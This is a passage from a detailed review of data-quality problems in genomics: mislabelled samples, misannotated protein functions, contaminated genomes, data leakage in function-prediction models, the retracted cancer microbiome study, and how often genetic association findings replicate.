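| ENCODE (Javed and colleagues) | Genotype | About 1% of 8,851 experiments | – |
| GEO methylation data (Heiss and Just) | Sex chromosomes | 1.6% of 8,327 samples | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| GEO expression data (Toker and colleagues) | Sex-linked genes | 2.0% of 4,160 samples | 32 of 70 (46%) |
| Human expression studies with both sexes (Flynn and colleagues) | Model of sex-linked genes | 3.1% of samples | 52% |

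A 2 percent error rate among samples can affect nearly half of all datasets because the average dataset in Toker and colleagues' collection had 59 samples, which means about one wrong label each. Errors were more concentrated in methylation data, where three of the 80 datasets held 58 of the 133 errors that Heiss and Just found. In the worst dataset, 38 of 69 samples were labeled with the wrong sex, about as many as random labeling would produce.

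The gap between ENCODE and the open archives is probably wider than the table shows. A genotype check catches a swap between any two donors, but a sex check misses swaps between two women or two men. Grinberg (2015), in *Erroneous sample annotation*, notes that in a dataset with similar numbers of each, only about half of all mix-ups will appear as the wrong sex. The true rate in expression data would therefore be nearer 4 percent than 2 if all the mismatches came from swaps, but would stay at 2 if they all came from mistyped sex. The study Grinberg describes found errors in 40 percent of 45 datasets, close to Toker and colleagues' figure.

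Automated sex checks also make mistakes. *Large-scale automated detection reveals pervasive sex imbalance in biomedical research* reports that inferred sex matched hand-curated labels in 97 percent of about 30,000 samples. The remaining 3 percent is as large as the error rate Flynn and colleagues report, so some of their mismatches may be the model's errors. Toker and colleagues' figure is safer on this point because they confirmed every mismatch by hand and set aside 34 ambiguous samples.

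Some of the errors happened in the laboratory. Toker and colleagues found four studies that used brain tissue from the same collection of people. If the collection's records had the wrong sex for someone, every study that used that person's tissue should show the same mismatch. Instead, one study had one mismatch and another had five, all for different people, and the other studies had the right sex for each of them. The most likely explanation is that someone mixed up the tubes.

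Checking the original paper seldom helps. Toker and colleagues could compare individual samples in 12 of the affected publications, and all 12 contained the same sex errors as GEO. ENCODE keeps much fuller records of its samples, so Javed and colleagues could trace the true donors and correct all the mislabelled datasets.

Laboratories can find many of these errors before they deposit their data. *A catalog of transcriptome genetic regulation in a consanguineous Middle Eastern biobank* describes a project that compared each participant's RNA with the same person's genome sequence. The team found 4 swaps and 43 probable cases of contamination, and kept 1,882 samples.

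### What went wrong at ENCODE

Javed and colleagues compared each ENCODE experiment with three others from its supposed donor. They flagged 256 experiments, or 3 percent, and judged that about 1 percent of all the experiments had a substantive labelling error. For example, four flagged experiments were labelled K562, a leukaemia cell line, but two had used a different line of blood cells and two had used a line of kidney cells.

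Other errors came from years of inconsistent naming. ENCODE's records attributed its HUVECs, the cells that line the umbilical vein, to two donors, but the genotypes came from at least five. Laboratories had bought these cells many times over more than a decade. Some had recorded several donors under one name, and others had recorded one donor under two names. Earlier quality checks missed this because all the samples were HUVECs and had similar epigenomes. The mistake is nearly harmless in a catalogue of cell types, but a study of how people differ would count some differences between donors as noise.

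A genotype check cannot detect a mistake about what the laboratory measured in the cells. Lang, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *GenoPipe*, examined ENCODE experiments on cells with an artificial tag attached to one gene. The tag's sequence appears in the reads next to that gene, so software can identify the tagged gene. Three experiments labelled ID3 had the tag on NR4A1, and three labelled NR4A1 had it on ID3.

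Researchers can also look for experiments that do not fit the rest of the data. In *Regulatory genomic circuitry of human disease loci by integrative epigenomics*, Boix, James and colleagues (2021) combined 3,030 sets of measurements from ENCODE and related projects into a resource called EpiMap. They used software to predict each set from other measurements of the same sample and from similar samples, and removed 138 sets (4.6 percent) that disagreed badly with the prediction. These sets also scored worse on separate measures of quality, and some looked like swapped samples or antibodies. Not all 138 were necessarily mislabeled, because a failed experiment would also disagree with its prediction, and so might a correct measurement of an unusual cell.

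### Blank fields and lost uses

Flynn and colleagues found no recorded sex for 70.7 percent of human microarray samples. Some recorded labels are clearly wrong. *What is the real value of omics data?* reports that depositors in the Sequence Read Archive had labeled HEK293, a widely used cell line that came from a female, as male. Depositors have also become more likely to omit the line's sex. A wrong sex label matters little for most work on HEK293, but it casts doubt on the depositor's other entries.

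Software can fill in missing sex labels from gene expression, though not reliably for cell lines. Cells in culture often lose their Y chromosome, and Flynn and colleagues' model classified 37.8 percent of samples from male donors' cell lines as female. Researchers can check few other metadata fields this way, since gene expression doesn't show, for example, which of two doses a volunteer took or on which day a nurse drew the blood.

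Annotation errors do the most harm when they affect the variable under study. *RNA2HLA*, a tool that identifies people by a set of highly variable immune genes, found mislabelled samples in two of four published studies. It reports that one of the two, an experiment on paratyphoid fever, had assigned six blood samples to the wrong volunteers, and that researchers had used two of those samples to derive a set of genes for diagnosing the disease. *Consensus Pituitary Atlas* corrected the sex of five public mouse samples, two of which came from a study of how a high-fat diet affects males and females differently.

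### Copying a function from a relative

Biologists have tested only a small share of known proteins in the laboratory. de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, cite estimates that put the share of UniProt proteins with a link to experimental data somewhere between less than 0.5 and 15 percent. Databases infer the functions of the rest, mostly from similarity:

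1. A laboratory tests a protein, and a curator records its function.
2. Another laboratory sequences a new genome, and software translates its genes into proteins.
3. The software searches a database for known proteins that resemble each new one and copies the function of a close match.
4. The new protein enters the database with that function, where it can serve as the match for proteins from the next genome.

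Step 3 often works, because proteins with similar sequences usually descend from a common ancestor and many still have the same function. But genes duplicate during evolution, and the copies can develop different functions while their sequences stay similar. Changing a few amino acids may be enough to make an enzyme act on a different molecule. If the software copies the wrong function, step 4 makes that error available to be copied to every related protein annotated later.

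The most detailed measurement of the resulting errors is old, based on database entries from 2005. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) examined 7,255 sequences that databases had assigned to 37 enzyme families whose chemistry had been thoroughly worked out in the laboratory. It tested whether each sequence matched the known patterns of its family and of the wider group containing that family, had the amino acids that the reaction requires, and resembled the family closely enough overall. A sequence that failed any of these tests counted as an error.

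In Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the three collections that relied mainly on software (UniProt's unreviewed part, GenBank's protein collection and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways), the average error rate ranged from 5 to 63 percent across the six groups of families. In 10 of the 37 families, more than 80 percent of the assignments in at least one database were wrong. Published experiments contradicted only 6 of 1,155 classifications, and later laboratory tests of 27 of the sequences agreed with the classification in 26 cases.

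GenBank listed a bacterial protein as mandelate racemase, an enzyme that converts a molecule into its mirror image, but the protein's sequence matched fuconate dehydratase, which removes water from a sugar acid. Eleven other entries closely resembled this protein and had the same wrong name, probably because software had copied it. Of all the GenBank sequences assigned to mandelate racemase, 90 percent failed the test.

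Schnoes and colleagues found that annotation errors became more common as the databases grew. Almost none of the sequences deposited in 1993 were labeled with the wrong function, but about 40 percent of those deposited in 2005 were. When the team rechecked 111 of the wrong entries some time later, depositors had corrected only three. Most entries did not record the source of their annotated function, so a correction to one could not be carried over to its copies.

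These rates do not apply to proteins in general. Schnoes and colleagues chose groups in which similar enzymes carry out different reactions, where copying annotations is most likely to cause errors, and annotation methods have improved since 2005. But a later study, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, suggests that the problem persists in hard cases. In laboratory tests of 122 proteins from a single enzyme class, many did not carry out the expected reaction. The sequences of the other proteins in the class suggest that at least 78 percent of the class may have the wrong label.

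### Foreign DNA in reference genomes

A genome assembly can also contain sequence from another species. Bacteria live on and in most animals, laboratory reagents carry traces of DNA, and people who handle samples shed their own. The sequencing machine reads all of this DNA. Assembly software usually builds the foreign reads into short separate pieces, which the laboratory then submits under the name of the species it meant to sequence.

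Steinegger and Salzberg (2020), in *Terminating contamination*, searched for contamination by comparing sequences across the main divisions of life, such as bacteria, fungi, plants and animals. Nearly identical DNA should almost never occur in two of these groups, so when a short piece in one matched a long stretch in another, they counted the short piece as contamination. They found 2,161,746 contaminated entries (0.54 percent of the total) in GenBank and 114,035 (0.34 percent) in RefSeq, NCBI's more selective collection of reference sequences. (The paper's abstract swaps the two counts.)

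Even the best genomes were contaminated. An alternative version of part of human chromosome 10 ended in some 18,000 letters of bacterial DNA. The X chromosome of the laboratory worm *C. elegans* contained about 4,000 letters from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Steinegger and Salzberg checked the worm's original reads and found that only six covered this stretch, compared with about 100 at an average position elsewhere on the chromosome.

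The errors then pass into protein databases. Gene-finding software translates a foreign fragment like any other, and the resulting protein is listed under the wrong species. In one case, fragments of sheep DNA produced 185 entries for a protein that probably doesn't exist. The entries were listed under widely separated groups of bacteria and were all at least 95 percent identical, which biologists would normally take as a sign that the protein does something essential.

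NCBI later built a more sensitive tool. In *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX*, Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues (2024) used it to screen the 1.6 million genomes in GenBank in April 2023 and flagged 23.4 million sequences, which held 2.9 million annotated proteins. The increase from 2 million sequences mostly reflects the better tool and a larger archive. Contamination's share of all the DNA letters in GenBank's genomes stayed roughly steady between 2017 and 2023, at about 0.16 percent in the latest screen, even though sequencing methods improved a good deal in those years.

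Half of the contaminated DNA came from just 161 genomes. One source was cornstarch used as an absorbent when shipping samples, which left 10 million letters of maize DNA in other species' genomes.

NCBI cleaned RefSeq until only about 0.01 percent of its sequence was suspected contamination, and in May 2023 it began screening new submissions with its contamination detection tool, FCS-GX. It cannot clean older GenBank records in the same way, because only the submitters can authorise changes to them. Anyone who trains a model on GenBank therefore has to remove the contamination themselves, using the lists that NCBI publishes.

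For most purposes 0.16 percent is negligible, but in a search for something rare it can account for most of the results. For example, human fragments in bacterial genomes made human reads from tumours look bacterial in the cancer microbiome study that was later retracted.

### Predictions tested against their own sources

Machine learning could in principle improve on copying annotations from the nearest relative, because a model can learn which parts of a sequence matter for a function. One such model, DeepECTransformer, predicted functions for more than 450 uncharacterised *E. coli* proteins. Its developers tested three predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three enzymes had the predicted activity. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues then checked 453 of the predictions by hand against the literature, databases and the known biochemistry of the bacterium.

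| Outcome | Proteins |
|---|---|
| UniProt already had the same prediction | 121 |
| UniProt already had the function, but with no classification number or an incomplete one | 15 |
| Right, but vaguer than the UniProt entry | 27 |
| Right and not yet in UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| The same function assigned to many unrelated proteins | 126 |

Only 3 of the 166 correct predictions contained information that was not already in UniProt. Of the 121 exact matches, 87 percent had been in the version of UniProt that supplied the training data, so the model had probably been trained on the answers.

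The 245 predictions in the last two rows, 54 percent of the total, conflict with the evidence. Some are biologically implausible. The model labelled one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a molecule that *E. coli* does not produce, and 12 others as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor, although none of the 12 resembles one. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when a sequence provided little evidence of function, the model assigned labels that were frequent in its training data.

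The 119 contradicted predictions are the best-supported part of this count. The evidence for including the other 126 is largely repetition and the families to which the proteins belong. The review also covers only one model on one bacterium, and only proteins on which every earlier method had failed, so the 54 percent figure is a poor guide to how the model does on ordinary proteins.

The laboratory tests also did not establish that the predictions were correct. One of the three tested proteins, YciO, carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube, but more than 10,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known to perform it, and YciO does not perform it in living cells.

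The overlap with the training data is a form of data leakage, and removing duplicate proteins from the test set does not always fix it. Suppose a database assigned functions to two groups of proteins by the same similarity rule, and a developer trains a model on one group and tests it on the other. A model that has learned the rule will score well, even on proteins that the rule labels incorrectly. Because the score measures agreement with the database, a model that correctly predicted a different function for those proteins would score lower.

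De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues report that two recent tools for predicting enzyme function scored from 10 to 80 percent on standard measures, depending on the test set. Machine-learning methods did poorly on a set of enzymes that appeared in none of the training data.

It is hard to find test answers that do not come from the same few curators who labelled the training data. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, report that UniProt's curators helped annotate the training proteins for CAFA, a leading contest in predicting protein function, and also supplied a curated test set. This is reasonable if the test answers come from new experiments, because a model cannot have learned results that did not yet exist, but it would be circular if they came from the inferences that produced the training labels.

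### AI-written names in the databases

The output of these models now goes back into the databases that trained them. ProtNLM, a Google language model, writes a short English description of a protein from its sequence. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* explains that ProtNLM's developers trained part of it to predict the name field of millions of UniProt entries, after cleaning up the names. By 2024 UniProt had used ProtNLM to name more than 28 million proteins it had previously listed as "uncharacterized", according to Bateman and colleagues. That was about 11 percent of its 246 million entries at the time.

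The current number may be lower, because UniProt has since been cutting its unreviewed entries. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) found in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* that the cuts would leave about 141 million entries in the database.

A name from ProtNLM may well be better than no name, and may be better than one copied from a distantly related protein. But if a developer downloads UniProt's names to train a new model, the new model learns partly from the old model's guesses, and a test set from the same download will score it as correct when it repeats them. Copying names by similarity created the same kind of loop in the 1990s, one protein at a time. A model can write millions of names in one release, and all of them will share any systematic bias it has.

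UniProt is selective about the predictions it accepts. It ran a contest to predict which parts of proteins bind metals, and Bateman and colleagues report that all the entries contained many false positives. Schnoes and colleagues recommended that databases attach a code to each annotation stating what evidence supports it, as Swiss-Prot already does. With these codes, a developer can train a model only on annotations backed by experiments, or at least test it on them. This is no longer possible when another database copies an annotation without its code.

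### When wrong labels average out

People often argue that large models tolerate some random error in their labels, and for many sample labels this is true. Suppose a developer trains a model to recognise tissues, and 200 of the 10,000 samples labelled "liver" come from various other tissues. Only the 9,800 correct samples share a pattern, so the model will learn the liver's pattern. Toker and colleagues similarly concede that one mixed-up sample is unlikely to change the conclusions of an ordinary study if the study is large enough.

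The reply holds only if the errors are a minority and differ from one another, and neither is true of the worst protein families. Of the wrong functions that Schnoes and colleagues found in GenBank's collection, 85 percent were more specific than the evidence supported. Because software copies labels between related proteins, the errors also cluster among similar sequences, where a model will learn them as a pattern. A model trained on the GenBank entries for mandelate racemase in 2005 would have had nine wrong examples for every right one, and adding more entries from the same source would have made it more confident in the wrong answer.

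Annotation errors can affect a large share of a small dataset. In one methylation dataset that Heiss and Just checked, 5 of the 11 samples were labeled with the wrong sex. Those five errors would matter little to a general model of human tissue built from thousands of pooled datasets, but they would still undermine a conclusion about sex differences that relied on those 11 samples.

A larger test set gives a more precise measure of how often a model agrees with the labels, but it does not remove the effect of wrong labels. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score 90 percent, and a model that has learned to repeat the database's errors can score higher.

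## The cancer microbiome study that was retracted

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore, Kopylova and colleagues at the University of California San Diego searched 17,625 samples from the public TCGA dataset for genetic material from microbes. They reported a distinctive microbial signature in 32 of the 33 cancers, and most of their classifiers told cancers apart with 95 to 100 percent accuracy. These results turned out to rest on wrongly labelled sequences and a faulty correction.

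The idea was reasonable. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes cervical cancer, and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach cancer. Data from tumours sequenced to study human genes may therefore include reads from such microbes. The team worked in four steps:

1. They took the reads that TCGA's software had failed to match to the human genome.
2. A program called Kraken compared these reads with about 60,000 microbial genomes and counted the matches to each of 1,993 genera (groups of related species).
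3. A method called Voom-SNM adjusted the counts to remove differences between sequencing centres and other technical effects.
4. They trained classifiers on the adjusted counts to tell one cancer from all the others, or a tumour from healthy tissue.

They also built blood-based classifiers for 20 cancers, which raised hopes of a blood test. The work helped launch a start-up, Micronoma, and other papers cited it 610 times, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024).

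Some of the microbes that the classifiers relied on made no biological sense. The most important one for adrenal cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top feature for prostate cancer was a microbe from deep-sea vents, and for bladder cancer a bacterium that lives on seaweed. Oddities like these prompted Gihawi, Ge and colleagues to re-examine the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023). Their group included Steven Salzberg, who had earlier measured contamination in GenBank and whose laboratory had developed Kraken.

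### Human reads counted as bacteria

Some of the reads left over from step 1 were human, because matching software misses some human reads and TCGA had used older, incomplete versions of the human genome. Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from 1,255 samples of three cancers with a complete human genome. They identified 14.5 percent of the leftover reads from head and neck cancer as human, 19.5 percent from bladder cancer and 51 percent from breast cancer. The average sample had carried between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads into step 2.

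Kraken assigns a read by looking for exact matches of at least 31 letters. The San Diego database left out the human genome, so Kraken could not label any read as human. The database included many draft bacterial genomes, some of which contained stray pieces of human DNA, and Kraken labeled human reads that matched those pieces as bacterial.

In 156 bladder samples, the average count for *Streptococcus* fell from 560,000 to 36 when Gihawi and colleagues removed the human reads and used only finished bacterial genomes. *Mycobacterium* fell from 411,000 to 6 and *Staphylococcus* from 241,000 to 266.

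They traced the cause in a single bladder tumour, where the original study had reported 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads and they had found one. They built a database from all 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes in GenBank in 2016, the year the original team downloaded its genomes, and ran the tumour's leftover reads against it. Kraken labelled 1,434,287 read pairs as *Streptococcus*, but 98.1 percent of these reads also matched the human genome. When they added the human genome to the database and changed nothing else, the count dropped to 10,792.

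The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They found human sequence in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes in their database, just under 1 percent, and argued that this was too little to matter. They attributed the lower counts to the complete human genome, which did not exist in 2020. That is a fair defence of their conduct, but it doesn't make the original counts correct, because any read removed for being human was never bacterial.

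The 1 percent figure also measures the wrong thing. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that the human DNA in bacterial genomes usually comes from repeats, short sequences with a great many copies in the human genome. A single repeat in one bacterial genome can attract reads from every copy in the human genome.

The group of Rob Knight, who led the 2020 study, later showed that false matches to just a few microbial genomes can produce a misleading result. In *Incomplete human reference genomes can drive false sex biases*, Guccione, Patel and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,902 metastatic tumours and found that men and women seemed to have different tumour microbes. The difference disappeared when they filtered the reads against a human genome with a complete Y chromosome. In 100 of the samples, they examined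 5.6 million human reads that filtering against the older genome had missed, and 99.9 percent of these had matched just four microbes, including the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*.

### Numbers made from zeros

The second error arose in step 3. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any *Hepandensovirus* reads. It had two, and it was not one of the 79 adrenal cancer samples. Yet after normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low or lower.

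Although the virus was not there, a classifier can use its values to identify adrenal cancer with one rule, calling a sample adrenal cancer if its value is 3.078874655 or less. The rule finds 71 of the 79 adrenal samples (90 percent) and wrongly flags 77 of the other 17,546 (0.4 percent). Adrenal samples make up 0.4 percent of the collection but 48 percent of those the rule selects.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether this happened more widely. They selected genera and samples in which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values, and ran the original team's code on the result. The new classifiers had a median sensitivity of 94 percent (the share of a given cancer's samples they recognised) and a median specificity of 90 percent (the share of other samples they correctly rejected). For 14 of the 32 cancers, they did at least as well as the published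 classifiers.

It is less clear how the information got in, and Gihawi and colleagues could not identify the step that went wrong. Sepich-Poore and colleagues stress that they never gave Voom-SNM the cancer types. But they did give it the sequencing centre and the hospital, and they concede that the cancers were unevenly spread over both. According to Zhu and colleagues, all the adrenal samples came from one centre, at the University of North Carolina, as did all the samples of nine other cancers. This is a version of the confounded layout that makes batch correction fail. If the software shifts every value from one centre by the same amount, a column of zeros then shows where each sample was sequenced. The centre alone could not distinguish adrenal cancer from the other nine, so the hospital may have supplied the remaining information.

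Austin and Korem (2025), who also co-authored the reply, offer a more innocent explanation in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*. They point out that a common transformation can make an empty column informative without any leak. It replaces zeros with a tiny number, divides each value by the sample's geometric mean (a kind of average) and takes the logarithm. In their simulated data, the typical geometric mean was 0.018 in one group of samples and 0.0009 in the other. If the tiny number is 0.000001, a zero becomes ln(0.000001/0.018) = −9.8 in the first group and ln(0.000001/0.0009) = −6.8 in the second. The empty column then separates the groups perfectly because its values depend on what else is in each sample.

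Austin and Korem reproduced an association with cancer type in three of the four examples that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted, including *Hepandensovirus*. They show that informative zeros do not prove leakage. But their transformation depends on each sample's own contents, so it would give the 71 tumours slightly different values, and it does not readily explain why they all shared one value to nine decimal places. The transformation also makes the signal depend on the sample's other counts, most of which were human reads mislabelled as bacterial. Austin and Korem say that their work does not validate the original study.

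### Why the usual checks passed

Held-out accuracy, the standard test of a classifier, could not reveal either error. The team normalised the whole table before training, so any pattern that normalisation added to a cancer type's data was in both the training and test samples. Both sets also contained the human reads.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues ran several further checks, and their classifiers passed them all. When they shuffled the cancer labels, accuracy collapsed, as it should. But it would also collapse if the classifier relied on an artefact, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the artefact as well as to biology. This control can therefore detect a classifier that memorises noise, but it can't distinguish a microbial signal from a batch effect.

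Their best evidence came from training separate classifiers within each sequencing centre, on raw and on normalised counts. The two versions did equally well and relied on similar genera, so normalisation cannot have created all of the accuracy. But the raw counts still contained the human reads, which can carry information about the patient, such as their sex. The tumour data of Guccione and colleagues allowed a classifier to tell men from women, which is enough to rule out ovarian cancer in men and prostate cancer in women. Comparing samples within a sequencing centre also does not remove differences between hospitals.

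The team tried to exclude human reads by dropping all 145 genera with a contaminated genome, and accuracy held up. But the tool they used to find those genomes missed many. When they ran a more sensitive tool on a second database from the original study, it found 229 contaminated genomes, while the first had found 114.

They then repeated the whole analysis with stricter filtering of human reads and a cleaned database. The new classifiers still distinguished 24 cancers, with an average score of 0.95 for telling any two apart (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Human reads are unlikely to explain this result, but laboratory contamination still could, since an earlier TCGA study by Dohlman, Arguijo Mendoza and colleagues found that contaminating species differ between sequencing centres.

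Exposing the errors mostly took knowledge of biology and access to the raw reads. Somebody had to notice that a shrimp virus does not belong in an adrenal gland, and then compare the supposed bacterial reads with the human genome. TCGA's open data and the team's published code made this possible, but it still took more than three years.

### The retractions

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, four months after the reply appeared, and all the authors agreed. According to the notice, expert review had confirmed problems with some of the findings, and the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Knight called the retraction warranted but said the paper's major conclusions are true.

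By then, Gihawi and colleagues counted, more than a dozen studies had reused the original tables, and most had used the normalised ones. One study had used the tables to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew it in September 2025 after they repeated the work with an updated method and could not reproduce their results (*Retraction Note*, 2025).

A later study of fungi in tumours, by some of the same San Diego researchers, had a similar problem. It reported 656,503 reads of the yeast *Trichosporon asahii* in one lung sample. Ge and colleagues found that 99.99 percent of the sample's reads that matched the yeast fell on the same 80 letters of its genome, 58 of which were identical to a sequence used in Illumina's sequencing kits. The sequencing run had failed and produced almost nothing else.

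### What later surveys still find

Ge and colleagues then surveyed all 5,734 whole-genome samples in TCGA. They left out the RNA data because TCGA's protocol captured RNA by a long tail that bacterial RNA lacks, so any bacteria in those data are almost certainly contaminants. In the samples that both studies covered, half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high. The most common remaining microbes were species from skin, mouth and gut, and the most common fungus was baker's yeast, which often contaminates sequencing centres.

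The stricter analysis still detected the known cancer viruses. Fifty of 64 cervical tumours had more than 1,000 reads from a strain of HPV, compared with one of 66 non-tumour samples. Ge and colleagues found no evidence of a wider microbial community in any cancer, though they did not investigate every species they detected.

*Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared this survey with the San Diego team's updated one. For about 20 of 24 cancers, the microbes in one survey were more similar to those for the same cancer in the other survey than to those for different cancers. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of real biology. But both surveys analysed mostly the same tumours, so a contaminant that entered a sample at the hospital would appear in both.

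Checks against outside evidence gave mixed results. Both surveys identified HPV well, but neither reliably detected *H. pylori* in stomach cancer or hepatitis B in liver cancer. The results were worst for links between microbes and patient survival. One survey yielded 17 links and the other 68, with only four in common, and Ma and colleagues found about as many when they shuffled the samples at random.

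Two studies provide a better test because they use different patients. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, examined tumours from 8,908 patients in the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project, where batch effects were small enough not to need correction. Of 22 cancer types, only colorectal cancer had microbes distinctive enough to identify it reliably. Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, used their own method to study 16,369 tumours from the same project. After they removed likely contaminants, most cancer types were indistinguishable from the background. The studies are not fully independent because they share a data source, but neither supports the claim that nearly every cancer has its own microbial signature.

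## Which findings replicate in genomics and epigenomics

Researchers did not find most of the microbial signatures from TCGA when they looked for them in other patients. Few findings from public data are rechecked this thoroughly, and the results of those checks vary widely by branch of genomics. Links between DNA variants and disease usually replicate, but links between disease and methylation or gene expression often do not.

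A result reproduces when someone else gets it from the same data and analysis, which mainly tests for mistakes in the code. The grouping of mouse ENCODE tissues by species reproduced perfectly despite the batch effect behind it. A result replicates when it appears in newly collected data from similar people, and it generalises when it also holds in people who differ from the first group, for instance in ancestry. Replication is stronger evidence than reproduction, but two studies can share an error. If the patients in both smoke more than the healthy controls, both will link the disease to changes that smoking causes in the blood.

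### Why large searches produce false findings

Suppose software tests 1,000,000 possible links between a disease and some feature of the genome, and 100 of the links are real. The dataset is large enough to detect 80 percent of the real ones (statisticians call this 80 percent power). At the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, 5 percent of the false links also pass by chance. The search returns 80 real links and 49,995 false ones, so each reported link has about a 1 in 600 chance of being real.

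The table compares ways to improve on this. Retesting means taking each link that passed, testing it in a new dataset of the same size, and keeping it only if it meets the same 0.05 threshold with an effect in the same direction.

| Procedure | Real links found | False links found |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset, threshold 0.05 | 80 | 49,995 |
| Retest in a second dataset | 64 | 1,250 |
| Retest again in a third | 51 | 31 |
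| One dataset, threshold 5 in 100 million | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Same strict threshold, five times as many people | 80 | 0.05 |

A genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests variants across the whole genome without choosing any in advance, normally uses a significance threshold of 5 in 100 million. This threshold nearly eliminates chance findings, but a study that adopts it without adding participants will probably find nothing. Recovering the real links takes about five times as many people. Neither the strict threshold nor retesting removes a false link caused by an error that all the datasets share.

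Software has made such searches easy, as the recent surge in formulaic papers based on public health surveys shows. A reader who sees one significant result usually cannot tell whether the analyst tested one hypothesis or a million.

Estimates that pass a strict threshold also tend to be too large. A variant whose true effect is four times the standard error of its estimate passes the GWAS threshold of about 5.45 standard errors only when chance inflates the estimate by 36 percent or more, which happens about 7 percent of the time. Geneticists call this exaggeration the winner's curse. A second study with the same size and threshold would miss the variant about 93 percent of the time, although the effect is real. Replication rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the second study's power and threshold.

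### Depression and its candidate genes

Before whole-genome scans were affordable, researchers picked genes that seemed likely to matter and tested a few variants in each. For depression, the most popular choice was SLC6A4, the gene for the protein that clears serotonin from between neurons. A paper from the early 2000s, cited more than 8,000 times by 2018, reported that people with a short version of one stretch of this gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events.

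*The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that more than 1,500 articles on genetic association and depression had been published by 2013, covering almost 200 genes. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, existed for 26 of the genes, and seven reached significance.

Most studies of how genes and environment interact in psychiatry were far too small, with a median sample of 345 people. Detecting the strongest variant in a later GWAS of depression with 80 percent power would take about 34,100 people, even at a significance threshold of 0.05. A study of 345 would have about 6 percent power to detect it, barely above the 5 percent expected by chance, and about one in five of its significant results would point in the wrong direction. Yet 65 percent of the studies reported positive results. New claims were significant 96 percent of the time and attempts to replicate them 27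 percent of the time, which suggests that researchers and journals were selecting which results to publish.

In a preregistered 2019 study, geneticists tested the 18 most studied depression genes in samples totaling 621,214 people. For 16 of the genes, one variant dominated the literature. Only one of those 16 variants passed a lenient significance threshold on any of eight measures of depression, and each copy of it changed a person's symptom score by less than 2 percent. None of the variants interacted with trauma or poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Older meta-analyses had supported seven genes, but they only combined the biases of the published studies. Five of those seven genes were in this test, and none of their variants passed.

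Defenders of candidate genes had argued that studies with very large samples measure depression too crudely to detect such effects. The geneticists found in simulations that their sample would almost certainly have detected an effect that a study of 1,000 people had a 50 percent chance of finding, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma records had been decided by coin toss. In the same records, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66 percent, so the data were good enough to detect a known cause.

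GWAS has since linked many variants to depression. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) combined data from 688,808 people with depression and 4,364,225 without it. DRD2, which encodes a dopamine receptor and was one of the 18 old candidates, had the strongest signal of any gene. This is weak support for the old candidates as a group, because 1,568 of the 18,737 genes tested were associated with depression, and 18 genes picked at random would include one or two of them.

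Most of the diagnoses behind these results were rough. Health records supplied 54 percent of the effective sample of European ancestry, people's own reports 27 percent, and clinical interviews 4 percent. Even so, 569 of 570 genomic regions showed no sign that their effect depended on how a study defined depression. Random diagnostic errors weaken a genetic signal, but a sample this large can compensate.

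### How well genome-wide findings hold up

Early on, when researchers had published about 190 GWAS, *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* predicted that GWAS results would be very hard to replicate even with powerful, well-designed studies.

For each of nine traits, O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, compared an earlier GWAS with an independent one from UK Biobank, a study of some 500,000 British volunteers. They counted a variant as replicated if it reached genome-wide significance in both, with its effect in the same direction. Of 6,289 variants, 5,343 (85 percent) replicated. Many of these variants are neighbours that people inherit together, so the number of separate discoveries is much smaller.

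The replication rate was 94.8 percent for measured traits such as blood pressure and 58.1 percent for diseases. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis suggest that the rate for diseases was lower because health records define diseases loosely and because the second studies may have lacked statistical power. But asthma (56 percent) and eczema (53 percent) account for almost all of the shortfall. Coronary artery disease, the only other disease in the comparison, had a rate of 94 percent. The winner's curse predicts that effects will shrink on replication. Among replicated variants, effects on disease did shrink, by 18 percent, but effects on measured traits grew by 12 percent.

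Other comparisons give similar or lower figures, depending on how they count:

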